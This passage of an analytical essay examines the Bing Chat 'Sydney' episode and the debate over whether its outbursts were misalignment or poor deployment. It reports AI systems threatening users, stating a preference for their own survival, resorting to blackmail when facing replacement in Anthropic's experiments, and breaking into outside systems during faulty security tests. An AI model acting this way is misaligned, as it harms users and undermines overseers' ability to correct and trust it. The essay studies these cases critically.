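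There is good evidence that text moved through the search loop. Branwen warned that from about 16 February Bing was retrieving his comment, so nobody could test his hypothesis by asking the chatbot about itself. Willison (2023) described a harmless case from March, in which Bing said Google's chatbot Bard had been shut down. Bing cited a news article about a tweet in which Bard had said so, and Bard had relied on a joke in an online forum.

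It is harder to say whether such text made Bing more hostile on average. Thompson had found that search results often turned Sydney back into Bing, so the effect must have depended on what the search returned. Microsoft could also interrupt this loop fairly easily, because its ban on discussing the chatbot stopped many of the conversations in which Bing would have read about Sydney.

The training loop is harder to stop, because Microsoft can remove Sydney from its own training data but not from everyone else's. Branwen called Sydney "immortal" for this reason. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz wrote that the unapproved test in India had permanent consequences because it embedded the concept of Sydney in training data. The public launch is a more likely source of that concept, since the test left little public trace at the time and the conversations of February 2023 led to many articles.

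Later models seem to have learned about Sydney. Users have got Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, to imitate the persona, though this doesn't show that the persona appears unprompted.

In August 2024 Roose wrote in the *Times* that chatbots from other companies had become hostile towards him. When someone asked a version of Llama 3 for its opinion of him, the reply was a long rant that ended with a declaration of hatred for him. Much of the writing about Roose concerns Sydney, so the training loop is a plausible cause. But many of those articles also criticise him, and a model could repeat their criticism without imitating Sydney. Some chatbots can also search the web, so the search loop is another possible cause.

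Branwen's *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory*, a bibliography of the episode, includes a conversation with Google's Gemini that he labelled "Sydney Ending". The conversation, which spread widely in November 2024, was about the problems of ageing adults until Gemini abruptly told the student using it to die. The message resembles Sydney's, but a model could have learned to write it from many other sources.

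Tice and colleagues tested the general idea under controlled conditions in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, adding extra synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave to some models' training data and extra documents about AI systems that behave well to others'. The documents about bad behaviour made the models give misaligned answers more often, while those about good behaviour reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Further training to turn the models into assistants weakened these effects but did not remove them.

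This is much better evidence for the training loop than the anecdotes, because the researchers controlled the models' training data. It doesn't show how much Sydney in particular has contributed. The models were small by 2026 standards, and the researchers deliberately trained them on a high concentration of text about AI, while coverage of Bing Chat is a tiny part of a commercial model's training data.

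## Whether the episode was misalignment or poor deployment

Hubinger titled his list of conversations "Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned". John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that calling these examples misalignment was probably a mistake, and Mowshowitz quoted the reply at length.

Wentworth's argument starts from hallucination, the tendency of language models to write fluent statements with no basis in fact. A chatbot that can invent colleagues called Alice, Bob and Carol can also invent a plan to kill someone. So when Bing Chat told von Hagen that its rules mattered more than not harming him, this did not show that it would harm anyone to protect those rules, or even that it was aware of them. Wentworth would call a reply misaligned if it actually caused harm, or if the model had optimised it to cause harm, even unsuccessfully. He thought most of Hubinger's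 examples met neither condition, and that the chatbot was making a big show of being dangerous without seriously trying to pass as dangerous.

Another commenter suggested a simpler definition, that an AI is misaligned when it does what its designers tried to prevent. Wentworth fully accepted this, but said Hubinger did not seem to have chosen his examples on that basis. Hubinger replied that he had. By misalignment he meant behaviour that Microsoft and OpenAI presumably did not want, and his main complaint was that they had fine-tuned the model so badly.

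Most of the disagreement was therefore about what "misalignment" means. Bing Chat was plainly misaligned in Hubinger's sense, since Microsoft deleted some of its replies and said others fell outside its "designed tone". The conversations are poor evidence of misalignment in Wentworth's sense. In Hubinger's sense, the episode could also have been both misalignment and poor deployment, because Microsoft could have trained the chatbot badly and then released it anyway.

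He uses "misalignment" very broadly, however, to cover ChatGPT's invented sources as well as Bing's threats. One commenter thought Microsoft had more to fear from someone believing a false statement, losing money and suing. The reply was that one can always think of a worse failure, and that Bing's hostility towards users was bad and new compared with ChatGPT.

### What a threat is evidence of

Wentworth had also written that a threat does not "at all" imply that the model is working out how to act on it. One commenter thought this claim was overconfident, though he would have bet fairly heavily against any real intent behind Bing's threats. He knew of no principled way to tell a hallucination from goal-directed planning, and doubted that anyone else did.

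Others argued about probabilities. One person pointed out that people who are trying to kill you don't usually say so. Another replied that they are still far more likely to say so than people who aren't trying to kill you, and that this ratio is what matters.

Both can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one chatbot in 1,000 intends to harm its users, and that such a chatbot is ten times as likely to write a threat as one that doesn't. The odds of harmful intent are 1 to 999 before any threat and 10 to 999 after one, which is a probability of about 1%. The threat makes harmful intent about ten times as likely, but still very improbable.

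The ratio of ten is doubtful. A harmless language model that has learned to continue quarrels may threaten to kill someone much more readily than a harmless person would. Suppose that in heated conversations a harmful chatbot writes threats 50% of the time and a harmless one 40%. The ratio is then only 1.25, and a threat raises the probability that the chatbot is harmful from 0.1% to about 0.125%. Wentworth's "at all" is strictly true only if the ratio is exactly one, but he would be nearly right about a model like this.

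To get better evidence, one commenter suggested telling Bing Chat that seeing a certain actor's name would put the user's life in danger, then provoking it to see whether it used the name. Someone tried roughly this in about five conversations. The chatbot usually sounded annoyed, sometimes said it felt betrayed, and ended the conversation, but it never gave the name. This is slightly reassuring, because the chatbot had an easy way to try to hurt the user and didn't use it. But five conversations are very few, and the chatbot may not have treated the story as true.

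The more serious objection to Wentworth concerned systems that can act. A commenter imagined a later model that could send requests over the internet and had just written that it was thinking about ways to kill someone. Its next output would continue from that sentence, so it might send the requests that a character who had said this would send. Another commenter described systems where a language model writes a plan and a separate program turns each step into a robot's movements, so a written threat could become an instruction. A second model could check the plans for danger, but the commenter expected this to roughly double the computation needed and to become unreliable as models grew more capable.

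Bing Chat could run searches and write text, so it had few ways to carry out a threat. That is partly why Wentworth's distinction between writing a threat and carrying it out worked well for this system.

### The role-play account

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) developed the idea that chatbots like Bing play characters. The hidden instructions at the start of a conversation briefly describe a character, and the model continues the text as that character would. Because the description is short, the conversation soon adds to it or overrides it. A user can therefore get the model to play a very different character, even without meaning to.

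The roles a model can play come from its training text, which includes many love triangles with rejected lovers and many stories about machines that attack people to protect themselves. In one exchange with von Hagen, Bing Chat reportedly wrote that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Shanahan and colleagues point out that nearly everyone who writes "I" on the internet is a human with a body and a finite life. A model that learns to write in the first person therefore also learns to write about wanting to stay alive.

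They compare this to a game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having settled on an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, the model has not settled on one character at the start of a conversation. Many characters are consistent with the text so far, and each new reply rules some out.

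This helps explain how the same chatbot could threaten von Hagen and then describe him to Thompson as friendly and intelligent. It also means there was no true Sydney behind the polite Bing. Provoking the chatbot showed that the model could play nasty characters, which is unsurprising given what people write online, but did not expose an agenda.

*Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, a LessWrong post, described Sydney's childish outbursts as a good way to get past people's defences, and its author suspected that the model was producing them on purpose. A commenter replied that a character can have intentions without the model having any, and that careless fine-tuning had probably made this character dominant. The commenter added that users could still get Bing to play other characters who cared much less about being liked, which would be strange if the model had chosen Sydney to win people over.

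I find the commenter's explanation more convincing, but Shanahan and colleagues' role-play account describes base models. They said it was unclear how well the account holds after reinforcement learning, which might start to break down the distinction between the model and its characters. Their account therefore fits Bing Chat best if Branwen was right that Microsoft had skipped RLHF.

The role-play explanation is also hard to refute, because almost any scheming can be described as the role-play of a schemer. Shanahan and colleagues suggest some checks. If a model is making things up, its answers should vary widely when regenerated, whereas if it has learned something false, they should stay much the same. A model playing a deceiver should change its story depending on what each listener knows. These checks can help identify the role, but they can't show whether anything beyond a role is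 involved.

Whether a chatbot is only playing a part may matter less for safety than it seems. Shanahan and colleagues note that someone tricked by a chatbot into sending real money would take little comfort from learning that it was role-playing.

### Larger models and missing training

Hubinger also worried that this kind of behaviour might be harder to remove from larger models, which he called "the scary hypothesis". Microsoft had said that Bing's model was more powerful than ChatGPT's. This was one of several possibilities he offered, another being that Microsoft had trained the chatbot to have a different personality and had chosen badly.

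He pointed to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 study he co-wrote with Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic. They found that larger models more often expressed a desire to gain resources or preserve their goals. The effect was modest in one result that Branwen cited. Before any RLHF, the largest models gave the self-preserving answer about 60% of the time, while the smaller ones stayed close to the 50% expected by chance.

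Mowshowitz warned that expressing such a desire is "very different" from pursuing it, or from wanting anything at all. A LessWrong commenter added that the models in the study were playing an assistant, so the results might not apply to every use of a large model. Branwen replied that Sydney was also supposed to be an assistant, which was enough for his purposes. Another commenter raised the harder problem that the same study found large models tended to agree with their users, while Sydney was famous for arguing with them. Branwen answered that Sydney was fairly polite until someone started an argument, and that training on ordinary dialogue might have made it less agreeable. That is plausible, but it also shows that the study's results fit Bing only loosely.

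Hubinger was right that the model was larger, since Microsoft later confirmed that it was an early GPT-4. But GPT-4 did not have to behave like Sydney. When Shanahan and colleagues asked the version in ChatGPT about its use of "I" in May 2023, it replied that this was a linguistic convention and not a sign of consciousness. That is a single answer to a calm question, but ChatGPT with GPT-4 also never became known for threatening its users. This suggests that the model's size alone did not cause Sydney's behavior and that further training could largely keep such behavior from showing.

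Whether the episode was misalignment or poor deployment depends a good deal on whether Microsoft skipped RLHF. If it did, the main failure was releasing a model without enough training. If a full version of RLHF still produced Sydney, Hubinger's worry becomes much more serious. The evidence favours the view that Sydney had too little training, whether or not it included some RLHF.

Perez and colleagues found that some forms of RLHF made models more likely to say they did not want to be shut down. A company could therefore use RLHF to make a chatbot more polite and still find it making some of the statements that worried people about Sydney.

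In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky asked whether Bing's behavior was the first sign of the dangers he had been writing about, and answered "yes and no." He thought Bing was probably acting out a story it had seen before. He feared ambitious training by trial and error, which might give a system goals of its own, but he doubted that Bing had been through much of it. On this view, skipping RLHF makes Sydney's threats less likely to reflect real goals.

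Karnofsky's "yes" was about the companies. Nobody could clearly explain why Bing behaved as it did, and he found this disturbing in an industry racing to build more powerful systems. He expected that Microsoft would fairly easily make the chatbot less strange, and worried that this would falsely reassure people. I think this is the best short answer from the time, because it does not depend on Sydney having meant anything it wrote.

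### Mowshowitz's verdict and the warning

Mowshowitz did not take Sydney's threats or confessions as evidence of intent, because he thought a language model's text does not report whatever inner state it might have. He suspected that the people responsible for the launch had considered the worst that could happen and correctly concluded that it would do little real-world damage. He still thought the testing was unacceptable. Companies were racing and cutting corners when little was at stake, and he did not expect them to behave better when the stakes were much higher.

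He also described how a system like Sydney could gain power without wanting it. In his story, an AI search engine becomes the main way people find information, and it learns from the web to favour those who speak well of it. People and companies praise it to get better treatment, and critics become afraid to speak. The chatbot then says it should have more computing power and protection from being changed, because that is what such a character would say, and its supporters try to arrange this. Mowshowitz thought this particular scenario very unlikely, but he quoted someone who was already reluctant to criticise Bing's chatbot in public, despite knowing the fear was irrational.

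Mowshowitz hoped Sydney might work as a fire alarm because it had misbehaved openly while it was still weak. He had expected AI systems to seem obedient until they were powerful enough to be dangerous, by which time many ways of controlling them would no longer work. If people learned from the episode how poorly companies understood their own systems, they might prepare in time. But he also saw that it could set a bad precedent if companies mainly learned that they could release such a product and survive the complaints.

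In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), Gwern Branwen argued that such hopes are mistaken. He wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone can call it a minor bug. People who say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot are therefore saying only that they will be convinced by whatever convinces them.

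Branwen thought an AI's early attempts to manipulate or threaten people would look clumsy and even endearing, like a small child's threat to kill a parent. Sydney's threats were funny because everyone knew it could not carry them out. Microsoft patched the product, people made jokes and songs about Sydney, and each new outburst seemed more familiar. He compared this to industrial accidents, where investigators often find many earlier warnings that people ignored because nothing bad had followed immediately.

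The reactions to Bing support part of this argument. One LessWrong reader said the episode had led him to look more deeply into AI safety, while a commenter on another forum expected some people to conclude that Microsoft had dealt with the problem and there was nothing to worry about. But Branwen went too far in saying that there will be no warning shots. When another commenter cited the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he replied that it had killed nobody and yet caused an enormous backlash. He took this to show that public reactions have little to do with how serious an event is, but the backlash also shows that a near miss can sometimes change what people do.

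Investors did not treat Bing as much of a warning. Mowshowitz hoped they might punish companies for releasing untested systems by driving down their share prices. He reported that Microsoft's shares fell from a high of 272 dollars on 14 February to 258 on the 17th, which he called a 4% decline, though it is slightly over 5%. On 19 February the shares were still up 11% for the month, compared with 5% for a fund tracking the wider American market. Google's had fallen by about 10% after a product demonstration that, in his view, contained fewer errors than Microsoft's. A few days of share prices can reflect many things, but Microsoft's shareholders had little reason that month to wish the company had delayed Bing's release.

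### Later systems that could act

In Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, models from several companies worked as agents in fictional businesses, and some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Bing Chat had threatened Lazar with blackmail, but these models took steps to carry it out within the simulation. The researchers had deliberately left them few good alternatives, and a model could still have been playing a role in an obviously staged scenario. However, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail much more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested, which is hard to explain as a performance for the testers.

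In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reviewed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The testers had made a serious mistake, but the models had also behaved badly. Unlike Bing Chat's threats, the break-ins were actions with real victims, so they come much closer to what Wentworth meant by misalignment.
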